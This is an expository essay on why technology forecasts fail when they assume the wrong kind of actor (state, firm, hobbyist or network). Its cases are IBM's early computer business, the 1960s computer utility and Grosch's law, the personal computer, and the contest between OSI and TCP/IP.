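# Technology forecasts that assumed the wrong kind of actor

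## Kinds of actor, and how a forecast depends on them

A technology forecast is a statement that something will happen, or will probably happen, with a technology by some date, for example that a new kind of power station will supply half of a country's electricity. The forecaster has to assume how well the technology will work and what it will cost. The forecaster also has to assume who will pay for it, who will build it, who will bring it to users and who might stop it. These beliefs about people are the forecast's actor assumption, which often goes unstated because it seems obvious at the time.

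Computing in the mid-1950s is an example. International Business Machines (IBM), the leading maker of punched-card tabulating machines, had recently started to build electronic computers. Its largest source of computer revenue in 1955 was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a US Air Force system for tracking Soviet bombers, which brought in $47 million. Other military projects brought in $35 million, and programmable computers sold to businesses brought in $12 million. *We've been wrong about new technology before. Are we wrong about AI?* (2025), an article in the Future Perfect section of the news site Vox, takes these figures from *Building IBM* by the company veteran Emerson Pugh. It describes a hypothetical IBM researcher who looks at the 1955 numbers a year later and reports that computers will matter to the armed forces and hardly at all to the private sector. Military revenue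 was almost seven times business revenue, so most people would have reported the same. By 1958 businesses were paying IBM as much as SAGE was, by 1959 as much as the whole military, and by 1963 private computer revenue made up most of what IBM earned in the United States.

The 1955 figures are reasonably well supported. *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971 part 1* (1980), a history of the industry from the US government's antitrust suit against IBM, attributes more than half of IBM's domestic computer revenue over the 1950s to SAGE and the B-52 bomber programme together. IBM's own account of SAGE is harder to reconcile with these figures, since it attributes 80 per cent of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955 to SAGE alone. The Air Force awarded IBM the production contract only in February 1954, and Pugh's figures for 1955 put SAGE at about half. The 80 per cent seems more likely to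 be the share from all military work.

A forecaster who looked beyond the accounts to computer orders could have done better. Time's *The Brain Builders* reported that IBM had orders for 129 large computers, which would bring in nearly $50 million a year in rent from American industry, four times the business revenue of 1955. But even the orders were unclear evidence of private demand. According to *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's *Creating the Computer* (1988), the key customers for the early large machines were the military services and the aerospace companies that supplied them, so some of the industry spending in Time's figure was Air Force money.

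### Four kinds of actor and what they do

An actor is a kind of decision-maker that can change how a technology develops, and four kinds cover most of the history of computing, nuclear power and biotechnology. A state acts through its ministries, armed forces and public laboratories. A firm, whatever its size, depends on what it sells. A hobbyist builds or adapts a technology for personal use and interest, outside any firm or state programme. A network of people is a loose group that coordinates without a common owner, such as volunteer engineers writing a shared standard. Universities fit these categories badly, so it works better to classify their work by who pays for it and sets its aim. By that rule, the air-defence laboratory that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran in the 1950s counts as part of the state.

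Actors also differ in whether they invent, fund, build, spread or block a technology, and different actors often do these jobs. Magnetic core memory, which stores each binary digit in a small magnetic ring, is an example. Jay Forrester's group at MIT began work on it in 1949 and produced a better design than the groups exploring the same idea at Harvard and at the electronics company RCA. The Air Force funded the work because it wanted an air-defence computer. IBM built the resulting SAGE machines, learned to make the rings by the million, and in 1954 announced two commercial computers that used core memory, the 704 and the 705. History of Computer Communications, an online history, credits the 704 with making IBM the technological leader.

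The machines needed more than a good design to spread, since few customers knew what a computer was for. IBM trained customers' staff and helped them write programs, at no charge beyond the rent. Users also helped the machines spread. Engineers at aerospace companies that rented an earlier IBM machine, the 701, formed the group that grew into SHARE, an organisation of IBM users, and for most of the decade users and manufacturers shared software freely. This was a network of people, even though firms paid its members' salaries. Hobbyists played no part. A 701 rented for $20,000 a month, so a forecaster in 1955 had little reason to think about people who might want a computer at home.

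An account of who moved a technology therefore needs to give the actor's job, such as funding or building, as well as its kind, such as a state or a firm. Thomas Haigh's *Computing the American Way* (2009) describes a postwar United States in which the federal government had become the leading source of demand for technical computing and worked closely with business. In 1955 the state was the chief funder of IBM's computers and IBM built them. IBM was still the builder in 1963, but the imagined researcher was wrong about who would be paying by then. The leading actor is the kind of actor that did most to build or spread a technology in a given period, so a firm can lead even when a state pays for nearly everything.

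### Three mistakes about actors

Forecasters can name the wrong kind of actor, as the imagined researcher did in assuming the state would be the lasting customer. They can also name the right kind but pick the wrong member of it. John Curtiss correctly expected firms to win the computer market but backed the wrong ones. In 1946 Curtiss, who soon afterwards ran the computing programme at the US National Bureau of Standards, advised a market-research company that wanted to automate its tabulating. He recommended two start-ups, one of them the company of J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had built the wartime computer ENIAC, and added that such small outfits "may win the race". By the mid-1950s IBM had most of the American market, and as Haigh points out, almost all of its serious competitors were companies that had existed before anyone sold a computer.

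The remaining mistake is to leave out a blocking actor, which cannot build the technology but can stop it, delay it or raise its cost. Curtiss's own programme met one. In 1950 the Bureau finished SEAC, the first electronic stored-program computer in regular operation in the United States, for an estimated $188,000, when comparable projects cost three to ten times as much. Several small commercial machines later drew on its engineers and designs. A forecast based on these results would have predicted more of the same and missed the effect of a dispute over AD-X2, a battery additive that the Bureau had tested and found worthless. The manufacturer complained to Congress. The incoming Eisenhower administration suspended the Bureau's acting director, and in October 1953 the commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, who thought the Bureau was meddling with the market, ordered four of its major divisions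 transferred to the armed forces. The Bureau's budget fell by about half and its staff from 4,600 to 2,800. A month after Weeks's order, the National Academy of Sciences reported that the Bureau had been right about the additive.

Flamm adds that the first commercial computers were reaching the market in the same months, and that the armed forces were pressing less hard for a public agency to lead the work. The programme might have shrunk even without the battery affair, though probably not so fast.

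Naming the wrong kind of actor and forgetting a blocking actor are both mistakes about kinds. Backing the wrong firm or country is a different mistake, though the two are easy to confuse because the winner and loser can be so unlike each other. Haigh remarks that most European histories of computing tell of promising firms that American competitors crushed or bought. A forecaster who backed one of those firms picked the wrong firm but was right that a firm would win. This distinction depends on how one defines the kinds. If start-ups and established corporations counted as separate kinds, Curtiss's remark would be a mistake about kinds. Fixing the list of four kinds before looking at the cases at least keeps a critic from inventing a new one to fit each failure.

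### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

Some famous "failed forecasts" were scenarios, plans or targets. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and its author need not think it likely. In a plan or target, an organisation states what it intends to do. When a plan fails, the organisation may have lacked money, will or skill rather than foresight.

The record does not always distinguish forecasts from pledges. In 1953, when IBM was deciding whether to make a smaller and cheaper computer, the 650, its Washington office put in a figure of fifty machines for defence supply work in the federal government. *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971 part 1* lists this figure among the forecasts. *Military Roots* describes it as a pledge to sell fifty machines to government users, and says the pledge did much to launch the product. Both versions go back to the same IBM manager, Cuthbert Hurd. If it was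 a pledge, the people who gave the figure had promised to make it come true, so scoring it as a prediction would tell us little about how well they could forecast. Much the same applies to a government that publishes a figure for future nuclear capacity and also finances the plants.

### The test question

The test for each case is whether the forecast would have come true if the forecaster had named the right actor and kept every other assumption. If so, the actor assumption caused the failure; otherwise, something else caused it or had a large share in it. The usual other causes are a cost error, where the forecaster misjudged the price or technical difficulty; a demand error, where the forecaster misjudged how much people would want the technology; and a timing error, where the forecaster expected the right outcome too early or too late.

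The IBM 650 shows why the test is needed, because its forecasters seem at first simply to have had the wrong users in mind. Hurd's Applied Science group expected to place 200 machines at $3,500 a month, most of them with scientists and engineers. The Sales and Product Planning departments forecast zero, because they thought IBM could not produce the machine for $1,000 a month and that above that price only customers who already wanted giant calculators would take one. IBM set the rent at $3,250 or $3,750, depending on the model, based on an estimate of 250 machines, including the fifty from Washington. It ended up building about 1,800. One witness at the antitrust trial thought customers used the 650 more often for business than for science.

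The scientists and accountants who used the 650 often worked for the same company, so the kind of actor was the firm in either case. Chrysler, for example, put two 650s in its research department and one in accounting, where it did the payroll. The sales staff sold accounting machines and presumably had offices in mind already. Their forecast of zero was an error about demand, because it came from a belief about what an office would pay. The Applied Science group would have raised its forecast if someone had told it about the payrolls, but the size of the increase would also have depended on an estimate of demand. Another witness said of the industry's early days, "I don't think anyone visualized how large this business would become." IBM also kept improving the machine after its launch, adding alphabetic characters, a printer, tape drives and a disk, so the product that sold 1,800 units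 was not quite the one they had forecast.

The imagined memo of 1956 does better on the test, though not perfectly. Replacing the armed forces with firms as the main customer corrects the direction of the forecast but may not correct its speed. The same witness testified that in the early years computers saved customers little compared with the older methods, and that charging separately for training and support might have slowed their acceptance. Sales on the later scale needed cheaper machines, such as the 1401, of which IBM shipped more than 12,000 after 1958. A researcher who named the right customer but assumed constant prices would probably still have forecast too few computers. The memo's larger mistake was its assumption about the actor, but it also misjudged cost.

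Changing only the actor in the thought experiment is somewhat artificial, because different actors want different products at different prices and put up with different amounts of trouble. The Air Force could pay for a machine that nobody had built before, while a paper mill wanted one that came with someone to explain it. The answer to the test question will usually be a matter of degree.

A forecast can name the right actor and still get the date wrong. In 1947 Eckert and Mauchly's company signed a contract to sell a computer to the insurer Prudential, as History of Computer Communications recounts. Anyone who concluded that insurers would soon keep their files on computers was right about the actor but several years early. Eckert and Mauchly's first UNIVAC went to the Census Bureau in 1951, and Prudential maintained its life insurance files on an IBM 702, a model IBM first delivered in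 1955. The verdict on a forecast can also depend on the scoring date, the date when someone compares it with what happened. The imagined memo would have looked right in 1957 and badly wrong in 1963. In 1966, believers in the computer utility, the 1960s idea that large central machines would sell computing as power stations sell electricity, could point to an estimated 800 service bureaus selling computer time, with revenues growing at 40 per cent a year.

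Several kinds of evidence can help show how often technology forecasts fail because they assumed the wrong kind of actor. Case histories can show what a forecaster assumed and who made the decisions afterwards, though people mostly write up the failures. Comparisons between countries can show what became of the same technology under a different leading actor. Studies that score large sets of forecasts can show how often and in what ways forecasts fail, without selecting the famous ones. Theory can give reasons why one kind of actor should prevail under given conditions, and so help establish whether a forecaster could have known in advance. Changing the actors in a scenario, such as a current one about AI, shows how much its conclusion depends on them, but not whether its author chose the right ones.

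## Forecasts of central mainframe computing

In the 1960s many computer experts expected that most users would never own a computer. Users would instead rent time on a central machine, or mainframe, over telephone lines and pay for what they used, an arrangement called the computer utility. John McCarthy, a computer scientist who helped start MIT's work on shared machines, suggested in 1961 that computing might someday become a public utility like the telephone system. In 1967 the management writer Peter Drucker thought that in twenty years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant. Infostory's *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016) reprints the passage.

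Twenty years later large companies owned mainframes, smaller departmental computers and a great many personal computers. Hobbyists had opened up the personal computer business in the mid-1970s. But companies were already declining to give up their own machines by 1970, and cheap computer kits reached hobbyists in quantity only in 1975, so the computer utility does not fit well as a case of experts counting on giant suppliers and overlooking amateurs.

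### How one machine served many people

Most computers of the early 1960s ran one job at a time. A programmer handed in punched cards, waited, often for hours, and collected a printout that might report only a typing error. Much of the machine sat idle meanwhile. Manley Irwin wrote in *The Computer Utility* (1966) that some of the hardest scientific problems used less than a tenth of a computer's capacity. Irwin, a former economist at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, was then teaching at the University of New Hampshire.

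Time-sharing put the idle capacity to use by switching the computer rapidly between users' programs. It worked on each program for a fraction of a second and returned to it before the user noticed. Each user sat at a terminal, then a kind of electric typewriter, and seemed to have the whole machine. The SAGE air-defence system had used the technique in the 1950s for a single task, while the systems of the 1960s let people do unrelated work at the same time.

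MIT demonstrated a time-sharing system in November 1961, and Robert Fano described its later form in *The Computer Utility and the Community* (1967). Two IBM 7094 computers served some 180 terminals around the campus and in a few homes. Each computer could handle about thirty people at once while answering short requests within a few seconds. The special equipment made an installation about 50 percent more expensive than an ordinary one, and terminals and lines accounted for a fifth of the running costs. More than half of the hundred or so commands had begun as programs that users wrote for themselves. This surprised Fano because programmers had seldom used one another's work.

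Computer makers soon turned the idea into a product. Time reported that General Electric and Control Data were offering smaller businesses a share of a big computer, with as many as 500 customers on one machine.

### Grosch's law

The belief that the shared machine should be a very large one rested on a rule of thumb. Herbert Grosch, an early computing specialist, proposed in the late 1940s that the power of a computer grows as the square of its price:

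power = C × price²

Under Grosch's rule, at a given level of technology, a machine that costs ten times as much does a hundred times the work, so each calculation costs a tenth as much. *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (The Shape of Code, 2025) quotes a 1953 paper in which Grosch backed the rule with prices. A multiplication on a desk calculator cost four cents, while a large computer did a million an hour for $400, or twenty-five for a cent, a hundredfold saving. By the rule, the computer should then have been 10,000 times faster, which implies that a clerk did about a hundred multiplications an hour.

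The rule favors a single owner who sells computing to many customers. Suppose a large computer costs $1 million and a small one, with a hundredth of its power, costs $100,000. A hundred companies that each need a small computer's worth of work can buy their own for a total of $10 million, or they can share the large one. Its owner could charge each company half the price of a small computer and still collect five times what the large one cost. A bigger machine with more customers would be even more profitable, and the formula has no upper limit on profitable size.

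Measurements made the case for central computing look stronger. Lee Selwyn's *Economies of Scale in Computer Use* (1970), an MIT thesis on whether governments should regulate computing as a utility, reviewed work by Kenneth Knight, who compared machines introduced in the same year to hold technology constant. Knight estimated that computing power rose with price raised to an exponent of about 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work, rather than 2. At 3.1, ten times the money buys more than 1,200 times the power. Selwyn then added the costs of staff, supplies and premises, using the accounts of 1,039 federal computer installations. When hardware rent rose tenfold, total running costs rose only about sixfold.

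Selwyn noted that makers might set prices by a rule like Grosch's law whatever the machines cost to build, in which case the law would describe a pricing policy. Selwyn thought this plausible within one maker's range and unlikely across the market, because a fairly large number of firms sold computers. But History of Computer Communications gives IBM between 69 and 80 per cent of computer sales in every year from 1961 to 1967, and its nearest rival 5 per cent in 1967. Because IBM's range made up most of the market, its pricing may explain some of what looked like an effect of engineering.

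### Who would own the machines

*The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964), an article in *The Atlantic* by Martin Greenberger, who taught management at MIT, gives the fullest account of what kind of owner central computers would have. Power companies are usually allowed to be regulated monopolies for two reasons. They cannot store their product, so they have to build enough plant for the busiest hour, which makes plant expensive in relation to revenue. They also need a network of wires that it would be wasteful to build twice. An "information utility" would share the first problem but not the second, since it could use existing telephone lines.

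The argument for a monopoly rested on software rather than wires. The software to run the utility would be enormous, it might be useless on the next generation of machines, and competing companies would each have to write their own. Greenberger thought this might "tip the balance in favor of a regulated monopoly". He also valued the incentive that competition provides. If private companies won out, he expected one or two giants to dominate, probably drawn from the communications companies, the computer makers or the big computer users.

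Others thought competition was possible. Fano noted that a new supplier could reach customers over existing lines, so nothing made competition in one area uneconomic. He added that separate companies could connect their systems, as banks do to clear each other's cheques. Irwin thought the number of service bureaus already in business showed that entry was easy, and he expected vigorous competition. McCarthy (1972), in a paper for a 1970 conference in Bordeaux, also denied that time-sharing was a natural monopoly. He worried more about companies with exclusive programs or files, and wanted the programs and the machines to have different owners. In a 1965 text reproduced in Rough Type's *Cloud computing, circa 1965*, the telegraph company Western Union proposed itself as the national information utility and warned of "giantism" if the Bell telephone system took the role.

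These forecasters all assumed that the leading actor would be a firm, regulated or not. The firm would own the machine, and users would subscribe.

They also took seriously the actors that could keep others out of the market. Since 1956 a settlement with the Justice Department had let IBM process customers' data only through a separate subsidiary, and a similar one had kept AT&T, the parent of the Bell system, out of unregulated business. Irwin expected both companies to seek changes. He also described the case of Bunker-Ramo, which sold share prices to brokers by computer. When Bunker-Ramo began to let brokers send each other messages through its machine, Western Union refused to lease it lines, and the Bell system agreed only after negotiation. Companies that owned the lines could decide, at least for a time and without any ruling from a regulator, who entered the market.

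### Why companies kept their own computers

GE believed the forecast enough to invest in it. Its managers expected that in a couple of decades an in-house computer would be as rare as a company-owned generating plant, and they thought GE already had 40 per cent of the time-sharing market. Business Week expected that market to grow from $20 million to $2.5 billion in five years, a rate of more than 160 per cent a year. In May 1970 GE agreed to sell its computer business to Honeywell, keeping only the time-sharing operation in the United States and Canada, which had never made a profit.

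Telephone charges were a major reason these forecasts failed. According to History of Computer Communications, time-sharing lost money once a terminal was more than a hundred miles from the computer. Fano had expected terminals and communication to cost more, in most cases, than the computing itself. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation wrote in *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967) that communication was already the overriding limit, because the cost of computation was falling so fast. If computing gets cheaper faster than telephone calls do, it eventually becomes cheaper to move the computer to the user than to connect the user to a central utility. Baran added that the rules forbade pooling many users' traffic on an expensive line unless a single company was involved. Blocking actors were therefore responsible for part of the high cost, though it is hard to say how much cheaper the lines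 would have been under other rules.

Customers also liked having their own machines. Selwyn found that the overwhelming majority of installed computers were fairly small, even though large ones offered savings. Managers wanted control of the computer room and some of its prestige. They did not trust outsiders with company data, and they wanted to be able to use the machine at short notice. The computer was a small enough part of a company's costs that managers felt little pressure to share one with a competitor. Moving programs to another machine was also expensive.

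Selwyn did not take these habits as a sign that the utility would fail. His study of nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing suggested that firms were acting as if large machines were more economical, and he concluded that the best size might be larger than anything on sale. He wanted policy to lower the barriers to sharing computers. He listed customers' wish for control as one of those barriers, but it was also evidence that they would buy their own machines if small ones became cheap.

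Minicomputers were small enough for one department or laboratory, and the best-known early model, the PDP-8 from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), sold for about $18,000 in 1965. Between 1968 and 1972, according to History of Computer Communications, ninety-one new companies introduced minicomputers, helped by investors who would buy almost any technology stock. Meanwhile, IBM went on leasing and selling mainframes to companies that ran them in-house. Firms had therefore already proved the business half of the forecast wrong before hobbyists played a part.

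### From the Altair to the IBM PC

Household computing instead developed from the microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, which Intel began to sell in 1971. By 1974 Intel had a version powerful enough for a small general-purpose computer. The January 1975 issue of *Popular Electronics* showed the Altair 8800, a kit that MITS, a small electronics firm in Albuquerque, sold for just under $400. Buyers soldered together a box with switches, lights and almost no memory. MITS had hoped for a few hundred orders but shipped more than 5,000 machines by August.

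In March 1975, about thirty enthusiasts met in a garage in Menlo Park, California, and started the Homebrew Computer Club, whose members swapped circuit designs, programs and parts. Steve Wozniak, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, designed a computer partly to show to the other members. He and Steve Jobs sold about 200 of them in 1976 as the Apple I, for $666.66 each. The Apple II followed in 1977 at $1,298, in a plastic case and ready to use.

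By then established companies had entered the market. Commodore, a calculator maker, brought out the PET in 1977. Tandy sold its TRS-80, with a screen, for $600 through Radio Shack. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for a personal computer, gave offices a reason to buy an Apple II in 1979. IBM announced its Personal Computer in August 1981, starting at $1,565. It used an Intel processor and an operating system from Microsoft, so other manufacturers could copy it, and within about two years IBM's machine and its imitators were outselling Apple's computers.

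Hobbyists therefore opened the market but led it for perhaps only two years. Even then, one firm built the Altair and another made its processor. Hobbyists bought the machine when it could do very little, wrote software for it, designed add-on boards and founded some of the companies that followed.

### What the microprocessor did to Grosch's law

Grosch's law held that larger computers calculated more cheaply. But chip makers spread their costs over the number of identical processors they sell, and small computers sold in far larger numbers than mainframes. By the 1980s, statistical support for the law had weakened. Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law seemed to hold among machines of similar size but failed between size groups. Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found no economies of scale, and *Computer hardware performance* reported the same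 for mainframes and the largest minicomputers between 1981 and 1985.

Grosch did not accept this. In a column included in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he argued that a $5,000 desktop box runs out of numbers to crunch in less than a second, and that adding disks, more memory, printers and the software to manage them raises the price until the square root rule holds again. He had a point about complete systems. But his law concerned the cost of each calculation, and many buyers had few calculations to do. A household with a letter to type gained nothing from a machine that could type a million letters at a very low price each. It cared more about the upfront price, which a rule about unit cost does not predict.

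### Wrong actor or wrong price?

If Greenberger had named hobbyists instead of giant companies in 1964 but kept the same price assumptions, his forecast would have been worse, because no hobbyist could have paid for a computer at the prices then expected, in 1964 or for many years afterwards. If he had instead been told that a working computer would cost $600 in 1977, he would probably have wondered whether people might buy their own, even without hearing about the Homebrew club.

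McCarthy's 1972 paper put the price of a display terminal that worked over a telephone line at about $10,000 and predicted that an adequate one would cost between $500 and $1,000 by 1975. In 1977 Tandy sold an entire computer with a screen at the low end of that range. McCarthy had guessed roughly what a household would pay, but he expected it to buy a terminal rather than a computer. In footnotes written in 2000, he admitted that he had not anticipated the personal computer.

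The cost error looks like the main cause, and the change of actors like its effect. McCarthy disagreed. In *Home Terminals Revisited* (1987), he said his biggest error was failing to foresee that people would buy home computers rather than subscribe to a service. He denied that cheap chips explained it, since the processor was a small part of the price of a home system and did very little work. A computer with disks, a printer and enough memory cost much more than a terminal, and its owner had to make the backups. McCarthy was sure that his own home terminal, on a leased line to Stanford's machine, was cheaper.

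In his view, ownership won because of how sellers and buyers behave. When a company sells a computer outright, the customer carries the risk of not using it. Having paid, the customer has a reason to learn it and, if it disappoints, can hope that the next purchase will help. Many people also enjoy equipment, as they do cameras and boats. This explanation is about ordinary buyers, whom the forecasters had expected to subscribe, rather than hobbyists in particular.

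McCarthy's comparison is fair for someone with an office full of equipment and a university computer to dial into. It is less convincing for a family in 1977, which could buy a TRS-80 and had no such service nearby at a similar price. Cheap chips made owning a computer possible, and a preference for owning helps explain why so many people bought one when a subscription might have been cheaper.

There is some further evidence that the assumption about ownership did not depend on chip prices. If the forecasters had erred only about chips, they should have corrected themselves once chips were cheap. But in 1989, eight years after releasing its own personal computer, IBM published the conclusions of twenty research staff who had met for eighteen months to discuss the future of computing. According to Infostory, they expected a costly "global information utility" that drew on central databases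 and charged by use, with businesses joining first and homes last. The report discussed powerful workstations but never mentioned personal computers. Infostory's author, who wrote similar forecasts at DEC in those years, thinks, probably rightly, that the IBM staff were extrapolating from their employer's business.

On balance, the forecasts failed in the home mostly because they were wrong about cost. In business, that error and telephone charges together explain much of the failure. The assumption that users would subscribe made the error harder to notice. The hobbyists probably brought the market forward. Tandy and Commodore were selling computers by 1977, which suggests that the market would have opened within a few years anyway, though both companies might have waited longer if orders for the Altair had not encouraged them.

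### What insiders expected, and what they supposedly said

Many people in the industry did expect computers in the home. John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, recalled in Fourmilab's *The Computer Revolution* that almost anyone in the business in the 1960s and early 1970s, if told that computing would become ten thousand times cheaper, would have predicted one or more computers in every home. Though only a conditional recollection, this supports the view that forecasters failed to foresee the fall in price. Walker was writing when home computer sales had slowed so badly that companies in that market had become pariahs, and he saw the forecast of home computers as the one that had failed.

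Writers also described personally owned computers before hobbyists could buy them. In *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages* (1972), Alan Kay, who worked for Xerox, a large firm, imagined two nine-year-olds in a park linking their portable "DynaBooks" to play a space game. In 1967, Drucker thought it was technically possible for Sears, Roebuck to sell a plug-in appliance for schoolwork at the price of a television set, though it would draw on a central store of information.

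Two quotations have helped obscure this history. Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, supposedly estimated in 1943 that the world had a market for about five computers, but nobody has produced a record of this from that year. The quotation more likely comes from a remark by his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders from a sales trip for the 701 and came back with eighteen. The other quotation is from Ken Olsen, the head of DEC, who said in 1977 that nobody has any reason to want a computer at home. Olsen later explained that he had meant a central computer that would run the house.

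Even if both men had sincerely made these remarks, two sentences would be poor evidence of what experts believed. For a 2004 study, Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho read the published forecasts from the mid-1940s to 1964. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises their findings. Experts underestimated computers only before 1950. In the 1950s their expectations were wildly optimistic, but sales rose enough to bear them out. Schnaars and Carvalho open their article with Watson's supposed remark and conclude that it is misleading.

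The popularity of such stories also leads people to fake them. The fact-checking site Snopes found that a picture of a "home computer" that RAND supposedly designed in 1954 came from an image-editing contest. The original photograph showed a submarine control room in a museum. Snopes still repeats the general belief that forecasters of earlier decades failed to foresee small, cheap home computers, which is roughly the belief that made the picture convincing.

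### The scoring date

Irwin's forecast that data centres would sell computing to the general public within a decade had clearly failed by its 1976 deadline, and Drucker's had failed by 1987. McCarthy scored his paper in 2000, when people could book flights and read reviews online, and claimed "quite a few prophet points" for it. He had correctly predicted what people would do with computers at home, but was wrong about which computer would do the processing.

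The forecast began to come true in 2006, when Amazon started to rent out storage and processing power and charge by use. The industry came to call this cloud computing, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have well over half of the market. This is close to Greenberger's alternative to a regulated monopoly, an industry dominated by one or two giants. He had included big computer users in his list of candidates, and Irwin had described companies that sold computing as a sideline to another business, as Amazon, a retailer, went on to do. History of Information notes that *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, a 1966 book by the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill, covered much of what defines the cloud, including a supply that expands with demand and seems unlimited.

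McCarthy's second forecast did less well. Having learned from the home computer, he predicted in 1987 that products would remain easier to sell than services, but companies now rent much of their software by the month.

The cloud only partly vindicates the forecasters of the 1960s, because it arrived about thirty years after Irwin's date and for different reasons. Its suppliers fill warehouses with small computers instead of running a few of the giant ones that Grosch's law favoured. These small computers are built around descendants of the same cheap processors that undermined the computer utility, and the suppliers save money on power, staff and purchasing. Sending data over long distances had also become very cheap, which depended on common networking standards. Subscribers also own computers themselves, often several.

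## Forecasts of computer networks and the internet

In 1976 a study for SHARE, the organisation of IBM users, tried to identify what might hold back data processing between 1980 and 1985. It predicted that computer networks would grow but would not become "the predominant way of life" by 1985, and that remote access would grow much faster. Remote access meant using a terminal wired to a distant central machine, as in the computer utility, whereas a computer network joins machines that each do their own processing. Salus quotes the passage in *Getting It Wrong* as an example of poor forecasting, which is a little harsh. The internet of late 1985 joined only about two thousand computers, so the forecast about networks was right for its own deadline and looks wrong only if judged by a later date.

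People who expected computer networks to matter also had to assume who would run them. In the 1980s governments, telephone companies and large manufacturers expected to run them together, through official standards. In the early 1990s the American press mostly expected cable and telephone companies to run them. A few years later some writers expected users to govern the internet themselves, beyond the reach of any state.

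### Two designs for joining computers

Computers of different makes can exchange data only if they follow the same protocols, which are rules for the format and order of messages. In the 1970s the most promising protocols used packet switching, which breaks a message into small blocks that the receiving computer puts back together. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for the first packet-switched computer network, the ARPANET, which began running in 1969.

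Engineers disagreed about how packets should travel. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies wanted a "virtual circuit", a path that the equipment sets up before any data moves, as for a telephone call. The French engineer Louis Pouzin preferred datagrams, packets that the network routes separately, like letters in the post. According to Andrew Russell's history *OSI*, in IEEE Spectrum, IBM and the monopolies were also anxious to protect the revenue from their existing businesses. In 1975 an international group of researchers offered a datagram design to the telephone administrations' standards body, which rejected it as risky and untested. Vint Cerf, the group's first chairman, resigned and went to work at ARPA with Robert Kahn.

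There the two men directed work on the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol (TCP/IP). IP passes packets from one computer network to the next until they reach the right machine. TCP checks that all the packets have arrived and puts them in order. ARPA's contractors wrote the software and tested it on working machines.

Many of Cerf's former colleagues turned to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. In 1977 British representatives, with French and American support, proposed standards that would let computers from different makers communicate. They also hoped the standards would open the market to competitors of IBM and the telephone monopolies. The project became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Its designers divided communication into seven layers, from the cable at the bottom to applications such as email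 at the top, and separate committees wrote standards for each layer.

### The expected winner

By the mid-1980s OSI had the support of IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation, Honeywell, the European Economic Community and governments on three continents. General Motors, which had to connect dozens of plants full of incompatible machines, was a leading customer. In the United States, the Defense Department had made TCP/IP its standard while the National Bureau of Standards promoted OSI. In 1983 the two agencies asked the National Research Council to resolve the disagreement.

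In February 1985, a National Research Council committee found TCP and its OSI counterpart, TP-4, functionally equivalent (*Executive Summary of the NRC Report on Transport Protocols*, 1985). TCP had run the whole ARPANET for two years, and no large operational system had yet used TP-4. The committee nevertheless recommended that the Department of Defense move toward using TP-4 exclusively. It expected TP-4 to be cheaper because the rest of the world was adopting it, the Department was a small part of the market, and commercial suppliers could spread their costs over many more customers. The committee put the probable saving at 30 to 80 per cent. It also warned that waiting would leave more TCP systems to convert later.

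The committee heard from the internet's engineers. Cerf, by then at the telephone company MCI, briefed it, and Lawrence Landweber, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was a member. Landweber had led the creation of CSNET, a TCP/IP network for computer science departments. Thirty years later, in *Untold Internet* (2015), he complained that almost every country's government had actively opposed the internet.

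In a July 1987 memorandum, reprinted in *A DoD Statement on Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (Latham, 1988), Assistant Secretary of Defense Donald Latham wrote that OSI would become the Department's "sole mandatory interoperable protocol suite" two years after the government formally approved its purchasing standard. The government approved the standard in February 1989, which would have made OSI compulsory in February 1991. Latham's statement was partly a plan, since the Department could choose what it bought, so its failure reflected limits on the Department's power as well as its foresight.

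Companies also expected OSI to prevail. Bill Nowicki, who describes himself as the only TCP/IP person at Sun Microsystems in the 1980s, recalls that the marketing staff wanted twenty times as many people working on OSI because they thought businesses would use it and only a few researchers might want TCP. Carpenter's mailing-list message *OSI* (2013) includes his account.

### GOSIP and the unopened box

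OSI's committees had left so many options open that two products could both follow the standards and still fail to work together. The US government therefore wrote the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), which chose one combination of options for federal agencies to buy. The Bureau of Standards, which Congress renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, published it. The first version became mandatory for new computer networking purchases on 15 August 1990 (Nightingale, 1991, *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration*).

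People often took this to mean that agencies had to switch to OSI that month. But *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990), a joint statement by the internet's chief advocate and a NIST official, explained the same month that the rule applied only to purchases of new systems or major upgrades. Agencies could buy and use other protocols alongside OSI. An agency head could grant a waiver where OSI would hinder the agency's mission or cost too much, and NIST had no duty to enforce the rule. Cerf (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, recalls that the text was "crafted to allow TCP/IP to be used for an indefinite future" while OSI products matured.

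Some agencies seem to have needed no waiver. Nowicki thinks it was Milo Medin, a network engineer at NASA, who noticed that equipment only had to have OSI "available", so an agency did not need to buy the OSI software or use it. Carpenter had heard a stricter version, in which laboratories had to order and pay for the software but did not have to open the box. Both stories are second-hand, but they agree with a history paper quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022). That paper reports that many administrators kept their TCP/IP systems because the mandate covered only procurement. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, an OSI promoter that existed to test OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its internal network in 1987 because its supplier did not yet support OSI. One of its researchers told a trade magazine, "I realize it may look bad," as History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*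 reports.

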